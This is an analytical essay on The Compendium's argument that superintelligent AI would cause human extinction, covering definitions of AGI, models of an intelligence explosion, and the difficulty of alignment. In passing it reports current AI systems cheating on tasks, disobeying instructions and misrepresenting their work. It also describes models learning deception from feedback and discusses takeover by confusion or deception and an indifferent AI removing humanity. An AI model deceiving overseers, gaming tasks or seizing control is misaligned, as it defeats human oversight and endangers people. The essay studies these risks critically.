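# The Compendium's argument that superintelligent AI would cause human extinction

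## What The Compendium is and how it defines intelligence, AGI and superintelligence

*The Compendium* is an online document that Connor Leahy, Gabriel Alfour, Chris Scammell, Andrea Miotti and Adam Shimi published in October 2024. It argues that technology companies are racing to build artificial intelligence (AI) that can do anything a person can do at a computer, that such AI would soon surpass its makers, and that humanity risks extinction as a result. Researchers have disputed for decades whether people could keep control of machines more capable than themselves. The five authors think nobody currently knows how to do so.

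### The authors and their readers

In 2022, Leahy and Alfour founded Conjecture, a for-profit AI safety company in London, with Sid Black. According to the EA Forum's *Conjecture* (2022), an encyclopedia entry on an effective altruism site, most of the early staff came from EleutherAI, a volunteer collective that built large language models (the kind of AI behind chatbots) and released them for free. Scammell came to London the same year to work at Conjecture, according to Hayden Royster's *The Buddhist Technologists Working to Shape Future of AI* (2025). Miotti founded and runs ControlAI, a nonprofit that works in Britain and the United States on the risk of extinction from superintelligence, and Shimi has worked there as a policy researcher.

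Leahy explained why he and his co-authors wrote *The Compendium* in *Connor Leahy on Why Humanity Risks Extinction from AGI*, a November 2024 episode of the Future of Life Institute's podcast, hosted by Gus Docker. The idea was Leahy's, though he said his co-authors may have done more of the work. He said that arguments about AI risk were scattered across blog posts and interviews, and that most assumed technical knowledge or a philosophy that ordinary readers have no reason to share. He wanted the whole case in one place for people with no background in the subject. He also wanted to criticise AI companies and parts of the AI safety movement more openly than others had, and felt free to do so because his money "doesn't really depend on anyone". This slightly overstates his independence, since his company, Conjecture, sells AI software and has venture investors.

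By Leahy's account, The Compendium's new material was mostly political. When Leahy, Alfour and colleagues announced it, they said that most of its points had appeared before and that they would keep revising it, and they asked critics to tell them where the argument failed.

### The argument in four claims

Reduced to its skeleton, the case for extinction runs as follows.

1. AI is approaching AGI (artificial general intelligence), meaning AI that can do all the tasks a human can do on a computer, AI research included.
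2. AGI would soon yield superintelligence, meaning AI at least as capable as humanity as a whole, and then "godlike AI", so far beyond that level that humans could not resist it.
3. Nobody knows how to control such systems.
4. Humanity therefore dies out by default.

"By default" here means if somebody builds superintelligence before anybody knows how to align or control it. The Compendium's front page is also conditional, saying "it would be game over" if the companies succeed in making AI that outsmarts humanity, because no one knows how to stay in control. A reader could accept all four claims and still expect humanity to survive, either because governments will stop the race or because researchers will solve the control problem in time. Leahy and colleagues think governments could stop the race, but doubt that researchers will solve the problem in time. In their summary they "suspect"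 that too little time remains, which is weaker than a forecast of doom.

Alignment means making an AI system pursue the goals and principles that people intend. In the Future of Life Institute interview, Leahy described it as a causal chain that leads from human wishes, through the machine, to what happens in the world. He gave the compiler, the program that turns a programmer's text into instructions for a processor, as a humble example. Indifference means that an AI lacks concern for human survival, which is different from hostility, and The Compendium expects indifference. Disempowerment means that humanity permanently loses its influence over the future, whether or not anyone is left alive. Leahy's phrase "game over" covers both disempowerment and extinction. He said that once an uncontrolled superintelligence exists, people no longer affect the future, and that they might die at once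 or "hang around for a little bit".

### Intelligence as a collection of tasks

Claims that AI will outsmart people presuppose some way to compare the two. The Compendium acknowledges that humanity "lacks a formal theory of intelligence" and relies instead on the observation that AI can do more and more of what people can do.

Leahy told Docker that the missing theory would yield statements such as "to drive a car, a system must be at least this intelligent". The closest example he could name was a result about sorting. A list of *n* items can be arranged in *n*! different orders (*n* × (*n* − 1) × … × 1), and comparing two items can at best halve the number of orders still possible. Any method that sorts by comparison therefore needs at least log₂(*n*!) comparisons in the worst case, which grows roughly as *n* log *n*. Ten items have 3,628,800 possible orders, so no such method can guarantee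 to sort them in fewer than 22 comparisons. Nobody can prove a comparable result about driving or running a company.

AI developers instead have scaling laws, which are formulas fitted to past results that relate a model's size, data and computing power to its average error in predicting text. In Leahy's view, these laws predict the error but not which abilities will come with it. He likened them to the work of Victorian naturalists, who correctly guessed that lions and tigers were related but knew nothing about genes.

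Mathematical definitions of intelligence exist. A well-known one adds up an agent's expected score in every environment that a computer could simulate, giving simple environments more weight. But no computer can calculate that sum exactly, and an engineer could not use it to predict what next year's model will be able to do. So The Compendium is right if it means that no theory predicts abilities, though it overstates the problem if it means that nobody has defined intelligence.

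Without such a theory, Leahy breaks intelligence down into smaller tasks. He told Docker that his job running a company consists of talking to people, guessing what they think, reasoning about products and the economy, making decisions, and writing. In 2024 he thought that ChatGPT could already do many of these tasks and that later systems would do the rest. He rejects the objection that machines lack "true" intelligence or "agency". He argues that such a term either means something measurable, such as the ability to pursue a goal over a long period, in which case we can observe AI improving at it, or refers to nothing. His company, Conjecture, bases its business on the same idea, describing all human labour as built on patterns of thought that software can learn.

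One can accept Leahy's method of judging AI by its capabilities without sharing his theory of mind. CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, defends this approach by arguing that a system able to plan, manipulate or deceive poses the same risks whether it has "real understanding" or only matches patterns very well. That seems right for a question about danger, since a person defrauded by a machine loses the money whether or not the machine understood the fraud.

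The harder problem is deciding which tasks to list. Someone may write good letters, read a balance sheet and judge character, and still manage a company badly, because combining these tasks over years is a further skill. Leahy partly concedes this when he says that AI still needs longer memory and more coherence. Learning an unfamiliar job is another such skill. The task-based view can include both only by counting "combine the other tasks" and "learn new ones" as tasks, and these are much harder to test than the rest.

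### From AGI to godlike AI

AGI is AI that can do everything on the list that a human can do at a computer. Superintelligence is the same standard applied to all of humanity together, and Leahy expects it within about six months of AGI. To describe it, he asked listeners to imagine that the United States government were a single sentient being, smarter than everyone on the planet.

The phrase "at a computer" excludes physical work such as plumbing and surgery from this definition of AGI. It also excludes taking the blame when something goes wrong, which Leahy observed is part of what lawyers and doctors are paid for. The law does not let an AI do that. AGI in this sense could therefore exist while many people still had jobs.

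The Compendium's summary uses "AGI" in two ways. It introduces AGI as artificial intelligence "that exceeds that of humans", but a few paragraphs later it says that AI will functionally be AGI once it can do all human tasks on a computer. The argument needs the second, lower threshold, because an AI that can do whatever people do at a computer can do AI research, and so can help to build its successor. A rapid rise in AI capability that comes about in this way is called an intelligence explosion. If AGI meant AI that already exceeds humans, the definition would include much of the progress needed to reach superintelligence, and the claim that AGI soon leads to superintelligence would seem stronger than it is.

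Even the lower threshold, AGI, doesn't specify which human the AI must match, and no single person can do all the computer work that people do. Keep the Future Human's *What are AGI and superintelligence?* resolves the ambiguity by setting a standard that no human meets. It says "full" AGI performs essentially all human cognitive tasks at or above the level of top experts, and can also learn new skills and apply them in new fields. For The Compendium's argument, an AI as good as a competent AI researcher might be enough to start the process, even if it were bad at unrelated tasks. That makes the second claim easier to satisfy than The Compendium's definition of AGI suggests, though an AI good only at research would not yet threaten anyone in the ways that the later claims describe.

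The Compendium defines godlike AI by its power over people rather than by a list of tasks, which makes it a different kind of level. If godlike AI means AI that humans could not resist, then their inability to resist it is true by definition. The argument still needs evidence that such an AI can exist, and that developers would reach it before they had learned to give it goals that people could live with.

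### Intelligence as prediction and steering

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares reach a similar conclusion about extinction from a different account of intelligence. In *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they too define intelligence by what it does. Just as an engine is whatever turns other energy into motion, whether a rocket or a hamster in a wheel, intelligence is whatever does the work of predicting what will happen and steering events towards some outcome. The stock market predicts share prices and the chess program Stockfish steers chessboards towards checkmate, though neither resembles a brain inside.

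Predictions can be scored objectively. Suppose an event happens eight times in ten, and a trainer rewards an AI in proportion to the probability it gave to the right answer. An honest forecast of 80 percent gets an average reward of 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, but a false claim of certainty gets 0.8, so the AI learns to exaggerate. If the reward is instead the logarithm of the probability, the average is 0.8 log *q* + 0.2 log(1 − *q*), which is highest when the forecast *q* is exactly 0.8, so the honest forecast gets the most reward. Logarithms also turn products into sums, so the total score is the same whether the AI predicts the colour of the sky and the wetness of the ground together or separately. Since everyone's forecasts are tested against the same reality, good predictors with the same information tend to agree.

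Agents that are equally good at steering can have different goals, as two equally skilled generals on opposite sides do. Yudkowsky and Soares cite a theorem of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern which says, in their rough summary, that an agent that pursues its aims without waste behaves as if it combined beliefs about the world with a "utility function", a ranking of outcomes that also determines how much risk it will take for each. Evidence can correct the agent's beliefs, but the theorem doesn't determine what the agent should want. More data and computing power will therefore tend to correct an AI's wrong predictions, but they will not by themselves move its goals towards ours.

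This exposes a gap in the task-based view. A list of tasks records what a system can do but not what it will try to do. That is enough for the claims about AGI and superintelligence, which concern ability, but not for the claim that humanity dies out, since a superintelligence that wanted people to flourish would score just as high on every task. Leahy and colleagues therefore also need an account of goals. Yudkowsky and Soares supply only an outline of one, because the theorem describes an ideal that, as they acknowledge, no finite mind attains, and it cannot be used to predict which goals training will produce. The two groups hardly differ on the state of the science. In *Intelligence Isn't Ineffable*, Yudkowsky and Soares say that the understanding of intelligence is at an early stage but attainable, and they compare present-day AI to alchemy, as Leahy does.

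### Whether intelligence is a single scale

*Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026) raises a more damaging objection, to the idea of levels itself. It criticizes ranking minds on a single scale, with narrow AI at the bottom however well it does its one job, humans and AGI at about the same level, and superintelligence above them. Forecasts of an intelligence explosion often depend on such a scale, because plotting intelligence against time requires a way to measure it. If intelligences have no linear order, whatever is growing exponentially cannot be intelligence.

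Weighting each ability turns a set of abilities into one number, but the choice of weights then determines which system counts as more intelligent. Suppose system A scores 10 at programming and 2 at negotiation, while system B scores 5 and 6. With equal weights, A has the higher average, 6 to 5.5. If negotiation counts double, B has the higher average, about 5.7 to 4.7. However, if one system is at least as good as the other at everything and better at something, it scores higher with any positive weights.

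The Compendium defines AGI as AI that can do *all* human computer tasks, so it can be assessed task by task, without a common scale of intelligence. Its definition of superintelligence, "at least as capable as humanity as a whole", also needs no common scale if it means at least as capable in each respect. Leahy's starting point, that intelligence is made of many smaller parts, is already closer to the critics' view than to the idea that intelligence can be measured along a single line.

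He cannot justify the single curve that he draws afterwards, because it needs a unit of ability. To show Docker why people underestimate AI, he imagined a century of progress that had produced three units of ability, with ability now doubling every two years. A straight-line forecast puts 100 units more than 3,000 years away, while doubling puts it about ten years away. The arithmetic is correct, but without a real unit, nobody can say that AI is 90 percent of the way to human intelligence, or that the gap is shrinking at a known rate. One can say that AI has overtaken people at particular tasks, and that some measurable ability, such as the length of the jobs it can finish, is growing exponentially. Whether AI will master the last few tasks on the same schedule is a separate question for each task.

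If intelligence is not a single scale, AI might also become too powerful to resist before it qualifies as AGI. On a single scale, it would pass the human level first. But a system with very uneven abilities might surpass people at hacking, persuasion, strategy and AI research, yet never strictly qualify as AGI because it could not match them at some trivial chore. Stockfish, for example, wins at chess even though it cannot hold a conversation. Rejecting the single scale therefore gives little reason to think the danger would begin only with AGI. However, it also means that being "more intelligent than humanity" no longer settles who would prevail, so The Compendium has to establish which abilities decide a contest for control of the world and show that AI is on course to lead in those.

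## Why the authors expect AGI to become superintelligence quickly

An AI skilled at AI research could go on to acquire the other abilities on the list, and Leahy and colleagues base their case for a fast change on this. They think AI progress is "bottlenecked by resources, not insights", so companies that can pay for enough chips and electricity should reach AGI without another great discovery. AGI can do AI research by definition. Because it is software, its developer can also make thousands of copies and have them think faster than people do. The copies build a better AI, which does better research, and the cycle repeats until it yields superintelligence.

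The mathematician I. J. Good gave the core of this argument in 1965, in a passage that Ord (2026) quotes in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. Good argued that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine far better than people at every intellectual activity could design still better machines. His argument doesn't establish how quickly this would happen. If each improvement took twice as long to find as the one before, machines would keep getting better, but people might still have decades to adjust.

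According to The Compendium, an AI "about as smart as humanity" could pass every frontier of human science within weeks or months. That period begins once AI is superintelligent, and Leahy allows about six months for getting there from AGI. The Compendium says only that this pace is possible, not that it is likely, but its summary says without qualification that AGI, once it exists, "will quickly scale".

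### Whether research labour is what AI lacks

Two steps of this argument are in tension. An intelligence explosion requires extra research labour to speed up AI progress considerably. But if a shortage of chips and power limits that progress, a million extra researchers would mostly be waiting to use the same machines.

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin et al., 2026), a Google DeepMind report on what might follow human-level AI, splits recent growth in "effective compute", which is computing power adjusted for better algorithms, into three factors. Each year a dollar buys about 1.5 times as much computing power, companies spend about 2.5 times as much on it, and better algorithms make each unit of it go about three times as far. Together these multiply to 11.25, which the report rounds down to a tenfold yearly increase. The unrounded figure is about 3.5 doublings a year, and about 1.6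 of them, nearly half, come from ideas for better algorithms.

Most of those algorithmic gains came from many small changes rather than a few breakthroughs, so much of what Leahy and colleagues say still holds. They can be right that AGI needs no great new insight, even if research staff make a large difference by finding small improvements. An automated staff could do that kind of work in bulk. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, estimate that once AI matches expert researchers at about today's running costs, a single leading company's computers could sustain the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, compared with the thousands such companies employ now.

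### A model of the feedback loop

The Compendium's supporters and critics can reduce their disagreement about whether progress would keep accelerating after that to a disagreement over one number. They can do this with a model from Eth and Davidson (2025), *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, written for the research organisation Forethought; the model does not come from The Compendium. Eth and Davidson suppose that AI takes over all AI research while the stock of chips stays fixed. Progress must then come from software, which includes the design of the AI, the training method, the data and the tools around the model. Software can improve a great deal without better chips. Between 2012 and 2017, researchers cut the computing power needed to run image recognition at a given standard to an eighteenth. A developer can also put a better program to work almost at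 once, whereas a better chip needs a factory.

Let *r* be the number of times software quality doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Researchers find the easy ideas first, so each doubling of quality takes 2^(1/*r*) times as much effort as the last. But each doubling of quality doubles the amount of research AI can do on the same chips. Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/*r*) ÷ 2 = 2^(1/*r* − 1) times as long as the last.

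With *r* = 1.2, the next doubling takes 1.78 times the effort, a workforce twice as large does the work, and it finishes in 0.89 of the time. Progress accelerates. With *r* = 0.7, the next doubling takes 2.69 times the effort and 1.35 times as long, so progress slows even though AI does all the research. The difference grows with every round, as it would if the first doubling took four months:

| *r* | Effort for each doubling, relative to the last | Time for each doubling, relative to the last | Time for the tenth doubling |
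|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 2.69 | 1.35 | 58 months |
| 1.0 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 4 months |
| 1.2 | 1.78 | 0.89 | 1.4 months |
| 1.9 | 1.44 | 0.72 | 6 days |

Published estimates mostly suggest that progress would accelerate. Eth and Davidson concluded that software had probably improved faster than the number of human researchers had grown, which puts *r* above 1. Chan and colleagues cite work by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill that found central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 in three subfields of AI research. They calculate that if *r* stayed in that range and nothing else slowed progress, the pace would rise tenfold within about a year and a half of full automation.

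That sounds close to The Compendium's time scale, but it depends heavily on where *r* falls between 1.2 and 1.9. If *r* is 1.9, software has to double in quality seven times, becoming about 130 times better, before progress is ten times as fast. If *r* is 1.2, it has to double twenty times, a millionfold improvement, and nobody knows whether software can improve that much. The historical data may also overstate *r*. Researchers made their past discoveries while their computing power was growing quickly, so a calculation that counts only researchers may credit them with progress that came from the extra computing power. On fixed hardware, *r* could be lower.

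*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* quantifies this uncertainty. It assumes that full automation initially speeds up progress by between 2 and 32 times, that there is a 60 percent chance that progress then accelerates, and that software can become between a million and ten million billion times more efficient before it reaches its limits. The simulation gives roughly a 40 percent chance that at least three years of progress happen in four months or less, and a 10 percent chance that at least ten years of progress do. These estimates are no more reliable than the guesses they are based on. Still, they give The Compendium's scenario a substantial probability, while offering little support for the unqualified claim that AGI "will" quickly become superintelligent.

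The model also describes a narrower event than an intelligence explosion. Ord points out that models of this kind track efficiency, so the amount of AI labour explodes but each worker is no cleverer than before. This may be enough for The Compendium, because it measures superintelligence against humanity as a whole. Genewein and colleagues think it would be hard to deny that millions or billions of human-level AIs, each running orders of magnitude faster than the first ones, amounted to superintelligence. Ord regards the efficiency model as something of a lower bound, because AIs doing the research would presumably make their successors cleverer if they could and if that worked better than improving efficiency.

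### How long one cycle takes

When *r* is above 1, the doubling times shrink so fast that their sum is finite. If *r* is 1.2 and the first doubling takes four months, infinitely many doublings would take about 37 months in total, after which software would be infinitely good. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects this to happen. An equation can fit well for a long time and still fail before it reaches infinity, much as exponential growth describes a young population of rabbits until the grass runs out.

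Ord's main objection concerns the generation time, which is the physical time it takes to get from an AI to its working successor. If the generation time stays fixed, capability cannot become infinite by any finite date, however large each improvement is. Capability can still grow faster than any exponential, so very rapid change remains possible. But Ord's result does show that equations that treat improvement as continuous leave out an important factor, the generation time.

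Training time is a problem for the Compendium's estimate of "weeks". Training a leading model can take three months or more, according to Chan and colleagues. At three months each, developers could train four generations in a year but not even one in a few weeks. A change that fast would have to come from improving an already trained model or from much shorter training runs. Both are possible. Developers already improve finished models with further training, and Eth and Davidson note that better algorithms have historically made training runs and experiments more efficient, so AI researchers could keep shortening the cycle. Chan and colleagues say that nobody knows how far such methods can go.

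### What could make the change gradual

A critic can accept that AI will do AI research and still expect it to improve slowly. One early reader of The Compendium objected that it seemed to assume a sudden jump soon after AGI. The reader thought it more likely that smart scientists would be checking the work of somewhat smarter ones. The argument for slower progress is that research depends on other things besides researchers.

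Computing power for experiments is probably the most serious constraint. An idea that works on a small model may fail on a large one, and AI researchers who think a thousand times faster still have to wait for the test. Chan and colleagues report that, on the limited data available, software alone could not produce an explosion if experiments had to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. The constraint would be weaker if researchers could learn what they need from small experiments. They can already extrapolate some results from very small models, but it is not known whether they can do so for the discoveries that matter most. The value of *r* does not settle this, because the simple model counts only labour.

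Tasks that AI cannot do would also limit how fast research speeds up. If AI did nine-tenths of a research project instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, the project would go ten times faster. Adding more AI would not speed it up further until AI took over some of the remaining tenth. This objection does not apply to AGI as Leahy and colleagues define it, because their AGI does every task. But it is relevant to how long it will take to reach AGI, and to whether a company would hand over every decision.

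Data may also run short. The supply of internet text is growing too slowly to sustain even the current rate of progress past 2028, and models that train naively on their own output can get worse. In mathematics and programming, developers have got round this by letting a model make many attempts and learn from the ones that succeed, but this method needs a reliable way to recognise success. Genewein and colleagues warn that self-improvement could stall or degenerate if nobody can build tests for general ability beyond the human level. Without such tests, an AI could not tell whether its successor was better. Recognising success is easier in AI research than in most fields, because an AI can quickly measure whether a change made training cheaper, though cheaper training is only part of what makes an AI more intelligent.

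Companies cannot increase their spending 2.5-fold every year for long, but AI would keep getting cheaper even if spending stopped growing. By Genewein and colleagues' figures, cheaper hardware and better algorithms would still cut the cost of a given AI task by three quarters each year. At that rate, work that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years. That would be fast by the standards of most industries, but far slower than The Compendium's timeline of weeks.

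Research also gets harder as a field matures. Keeping the number of transistors on a chip doubling on schedule takes about eighteen times as many researchers as it did in the 1970s. This growing need for researchers would slow AIs less than people, because a company could run twenty times as many AI researchers within hours if it took the computers from other work. But more copies of an AI cannot make a chemical reaction go faster, and biologists cannot simulate a new organism precisely enough to do without the real one. So The Compendium's claim that AI would surpass *all* human science within weeks or months is least plausible for biology and chemistry and most plausible for mathematics, where a computer can check a proof without an experiment.

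Genewein and colleagues list these constraints with the forces that might overcome each one, and leave open whether any would halt progress or only slow it. They do not conclude that the change will be gradual, and say that AI progress might well continue to accelerate.

### Evidence from inside the companies in 2026

AI now does a large part of AI companies' work. Chan and colleagues cite Anthropic figures showing that AI's share of approved code rose from a few percent in January 2025 to over 80 percent in May 2026. Between March and August 2026, the share of research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 to 26 percent. Both figures measure AI's share of the work, and a company can automate most of its coding without getting new ideas any faster. Chan and colleagues judge that the productivity gains are still too small to set off an intelligence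 explosion, but that newer systems are probably approaching the necessary level.

The tasks that AI can finish are also getting longer. Chan and colleagues report that the best systems now complete AI research tasks that take human experts hours to days, up from tasks of only a few seconds in 2023. In some situations, these systems predict which research ideas will work better than experts do. Tentative extrapolations of recent trends suggest that AI will complete months-long research projects by mid-2028. If the trends hold, they give a rough date for when AI could take over the research, but the speed of progress after that would still depend on *r* and the length of a cycle.

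Today's AI systems still need people to intervene. They sometimes disobey instructions, cheat on tasks or misrepresent their work, and OpenAI's GPT-6 fails some research debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete in hours or days. Systems that score well on benchmarks also don't always speed up real work. These failures are evidence against an intelligence explosion now, but they don't refute The Compendium, because its claim that an explosion would take weeks or months is about AI that no longer needs human help.

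The companies hold most of the data that could narrow the disagreement. To estimate *r* better, outsiders would need to know how each company divides its research spending between human staff, computing power for experiments and computing power to run AI researchers. They would also need to know how much experiments and long training runs slow progress. Some companies voluntarily publish a few such indicators, but Chan and colleagues call the coverage incomplete and uneven, and want policymakers to consider making standard reports mandatory.

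## Why the authors conclude that uncontrolled superintelligence means extinction

Leahy and colleagues have to show that an uncontrolled superintelligence would use its power in ways people could not survive, because an intelligence explosion would not by itself kill anyone. The strongest form of the argument has four premises.

1. When a much stronger party and a weaker one want incompatible things, the stronger one gets its way.
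2. Godlike AI would be much stronger than humanity.
3. If nobody has solved alignment, godlike AI's goals would differ from people's and would give human survival no weight.
4. Pursuing such goals on a large scale would destroy what humans need to live.

If all four are true, humanity dies out, though not because the AIs are malicious. Leahy and colleagues write that people would be "powerless to control" AIs that reshape the world, "indifferent to our fate", and compare this to what happens to ants when people build things. One early reader objected that someone who pursues a goal whatever the harm to others *is* malevolent, like a bank robber who only wants the money. That may be the correct use of the word, but the people harmed would be no better off.

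The premise about goals consists of two claims: that the AI's goals would differ from ours, and that they would leave no room for humans to survive. The Compendium argues at length for the first and says very little about the second.

### Strength and control

As readers quote it, The Compendium bases the first premise on the everyday observation that "powerful entities control weaker ones", and that the weak can fight back only to the extent that the strong are not really that strong. A critic replied that most armies could overthrow their governments, yet most countries do not have constant coups, even though no government can read or edit its generals' minds. A small driver also controls a very large dump truck.

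The army is a poor counterexample because it is made up of many agents. A general who ordered a coup would need the help of thousands of soldiers, many of whom would report the order instead. Copies of one AI might coordinate more easily, although another reader doubted that a billion copies would act as a unified force.

The truck is a better counterexample. It is stronger than its driver, but the driver can still control it because it has working controls and no goals of its own. However, the argument is about uncontrolled AI, which excludes a superintelligence with working controls. The example shows that strength matters only when goals conflict, and the dispute becomes whether developers can build those controls.

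In the Future of Life Institute interview, Leahy predicted that a takeover would be "mostly very confusing" rather than an open war. Markets and politics would behave strangely, new technologies would appear without anyone knowing who made them, and people would not agree on what was happening until it was too late. If so, humanity's numbers and weapons would be of little help, since nobody would know when to use them. As evidence, he says that people already struggle to learn what is happening in a war such as Ukraine's. This is some reason to think a capable deceiver could succeed, but it does not show how capable the deceiver would have to be.

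### The chess illustration

The Compendium uses chess to show how lopsided a contest with a superior mind can be. It puts the odds of an average player, rated 1200, beating a 2500-rated grandmaster at "1 to a million", and the odds of that player beating the best chess program, rated 3600, at essentially zero.

The first figure understates the amateur's prospects against the grandmaster by a factor of more than 500. Chess ratings use the Elo system, in which a player rated *d* points below an opponent has an expected score of 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(*d*/400)), where a win counts as one and a draw as half. A gap of 1,300 points gives 1 ÷ (1 + 10^3.25), or about 1 in 1,800. One in a million is the expected score for a gap of 2,400 points, the gap between the average player and the program. Even the corrected figures are extrapolations, because people rarely play rated games across such gaps and programs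 earn their ratings mostly against other programs.

The correction barely weakens the argument, since 1 in 1,800 is still hopeless. A more serious objection, from the critic of the first premise, is that chess is perfectly predictable, whereas reality contains chaotic systems, such as three bodies orbiting one another. In these systems a tiny measurement error can change the whole outcome, and no amount of intelligence can remove that error.

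Unpredictability handicaps both sides, however, and a small edge adds up over many rounds. A player with a 55 percent chance of winning each round will win a majority of 101 rounds about 84 percent of the time. Professional poker players make a living this way. Chance does make any single move risky, and an AI whose first attempt failed might not get a second if people then switched it off.

Another difference is that chess players begin with equal pieces, whereas humans currently own the power stations, the factories and the computers on which any AI runs. A grandmaster can beat a program that starts without its queen. The chess illustration is good evidence that a large enough gap in skill makes the outcome nearly certain, even if the loser cannot foresee how they will lose. But it does not help estimate how large the gap must be to overcome humanity's head start.

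### The species illustration

The authors' other illustration is the Holocene extinction, the loss of species that humans have caused since the last ice age. *Paleontological study of extinctions supports AI as a existential threat to humanity* gives the evidence that humans were responsible. People have caused extinctions on every continent they have inhabited, and the losses closely coincide with their arrival. Climate change is less likely to be the main cause, at least in the Americas, where animals had survived many similar changes without major losses. The people who killed off these animals mostly wanted food and land and had nothing against the species themselves.

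Most species have survived alongside humans, though. Biologists have documented roughly 900 extinctions since 1500 and have described about two million living species. The extinction count is certainly too low, because nobody has assessed most species, but even a hundredfold correction would leave the great majority alive. Humans have displaced the surviving species instead. Rollo reports in *Growth Mania and the AI Extinction Threat* that humans and their livestock now make up 95 percent of the mass of all mammals. Humans' effect on other species therefore supports a prediction of disempowerment better than a prediction of extinction.

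A defender of The Compendium could reply that humans need breathable air, fresh water and moderate temperatures, so when they preserve these for themselves, they also preserve them for many other animals. An AI that runs on electricity would not share these needs, so its indifference to us could be much more destructive than our indifference to animals has been.

A reader raised a different objection: the analogy can also run the other way. The reader argued that as people became more knowledgeable, they began to value animals, opened reserves for them and even started trying to bring back the mammoth, so a greater intelligence might protect us. Soares discusses a similar objection in *But why would the AI kill us?*, an essay that predates The Compendium. He notes that the number of horses fell dramatically once people had cars, and that the remaining horses are there because some people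 enjoy having them around. His example seems fairer to me than either one-sided version of the analogy because it covers both the decline and the survival. Once the weaker species stops being useful, its fate depends on whether the stronger one cares about it.

### Why the goals would differ

The Compendium ends its chapter on catastrophe with the question of why godlike AI would not follow our goals or care about humanity. It answers in the next chapter, on AI safety, by giving several reasons why alignment is hard.

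One difficulty is that people do not know what they want, or at least cannot agree on it. The Compendium says this difficulty "explodes" when moving from one person to cultures, religions and countries that disagree about immigration, the role of the state or morality itself. If nobody can reconcile these values, it argues, the future will belong to AI systems that defend "a shadow of what we actually care about".

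Conflicting values are hard to reconcile, even by majority vote. Suppose three equal groups rank three policies. One prefers A to B to C, another B to C to A, and the last C to A to B. Two groups out of three then prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, so majority rule yields no winner. But if human extinction is added as a fourth option and every group ranks it last, any sensible way of combining their preferences will reject it. Disagreement about values is therefore a good reason to fear that AI would impose some people's wishes on everyone else, but it gives little reason to fear that AI would kill everyone. One reader also suggested that developers could align AI to a constitution with procedures for settling conflicts and making amendments, so that nobody would have to resolve every moral dispute in advance.

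Even an agreed goal is dangerous if nobody can foresee what pursuing it will do. The Compendium argues that better foresight requires better science in every technical field. As a shortcut, the same reader proposed asking the AI what it expects to happen, which researchers call eliciting latent knowledge. This would help a great deal if it worked, but people would need a way to tell an honest answer from a convenient one, which is part of the original problem.

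Developers commonly train models with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training makes the highly rated kinds more likely. The Compendium calls this and similar methods "Whack-A-Mole fixes" because they teach a system not to show bad behaviour but may leave its cause in place. Leahy gives the example of a dog that has already had breakfast from one owner and begs the other for a second. The dog has learned from feedback what gets it fed, and deception happens to work.

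When a reader asked what evidence there was for this, another pointed to three papers from 2024. They found that safety training carries over poorly from chatbots to agents, which are AI systems that act through tools such as a web browser. A model that refused to explain how to do something harmful would often do it if it had the tools, though Claude 3.5 Sonnet still refused in 85 percent of cases. Some models did better when they reasoned first, which suggests that part of the problem was their failure to foresee consequences. These findings show that training can miss cases its designers cared about, but not that the models have a hidden hostile or indifferent goal.

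Leahy adds that developers cannot simply look for the fault, because AI is "grown, not written". Engineers can at least test a large database one function at a time, even if the program runs to millions of lines. A neural network has no such separate functions, so developers try it on examples and see whether the scores look good. He thinks this is acceptable for a chatbot but reckless for a system that runs governments or armies. If errors are independent, a system that averages one error per million decisions has only a 37 percent chance of making a million decisions without one. This supports his concern, but it would mean extinction only if a single error were fatal, and most errors in large institutions are not.

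The Compendium accepts that alignment could be solved step by step. Developers would have to stop after each new model until they understood every part of it, much as a chemist working with explosives makes sure each experiment is safe before trying it. The Compendium criticizes companies for instead taking the largest step they think they can get away with.

The Compendium argues that even if AI did the safety research, people would still have to check the work, which it compares to preschoolers reviewing "a million Einsteins". Checking a single breakthrough could take years. The reader who expected a more gradual change added that the checkers could make the AI reveal its unfinished reasoning and test it in extreme situations. Checking is also much easier than discovery in some fields, above all in mathematics. But a proof that an AI is safe would first need an exact definition of "safe",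 and the difficulties over human values make that hard to write.

Leahy and colleagues therefore say that alignment needs "Nobel-prize-level breakthroughs" and billions or trillions of dollars. *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* gives a lower estimate. It argues that AI safety, measured in person-years, looks harder than making steam engines safe but probably easier than the Apollo program, and that the work may be 10 to 20 percent done. But it agrees with Leahy and colleagues that the field is not on track to finish before superintelligence arrives.

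### From "alignment is hard" to "everyone dies"

If The Compendium is right about all of these difficulties, developers may well fail to give a superintelligence the goals they intend. But the goals it ends up with could still give some weight to human survival, as several readers noticed when the document appeared. One said that, apart from the comparison with a smarter species, it contained no detailed argument for extinction. Another wrote that the safety chapter explains why alignment is hard without explaining why AI would be "unaligned to the point of indifference". This reader observed that existing chatbots understand many human values and usually act on them, so The Compendium needs to explain why a modest difference in values would do far more harm as the AI grew more powerful.

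The authors agreed that the section needed work and said they were improving the arguments. They said several people, mostly very technical readers, had told them it was not detailed enough. Since then, they have continued to base their public case on power and control. In March 2025, Leahy and colleagues repeated the species comparison on the podcast *Machine Learning Street Talk*, under the heading of "intelligence domination". In May 2026, Miotti warned in *We are closer to AI extinction than we think* that the technology was accelerating "beyond anyone's ability to control it".

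Soares's essay supplies part of what is missing. He argues that a truly indifferent AI would kill us because our survival interferes with nearly any large project. Living things contain energy that the AI could use, and if the AI enclosed the sun to collect its power, the Earth would freeze. The far greater supply of energy elsewhere would not protect us, since an AI that cares nothing for us can take both. It would also have a reason to remove the one species known to be able to build a rival superintelligence. This is a good defence of the premise that large-scale pursuit of alien goals would be lethal, but Soares acknowledges that it assumes indifference and that this assumption needs its own argument.

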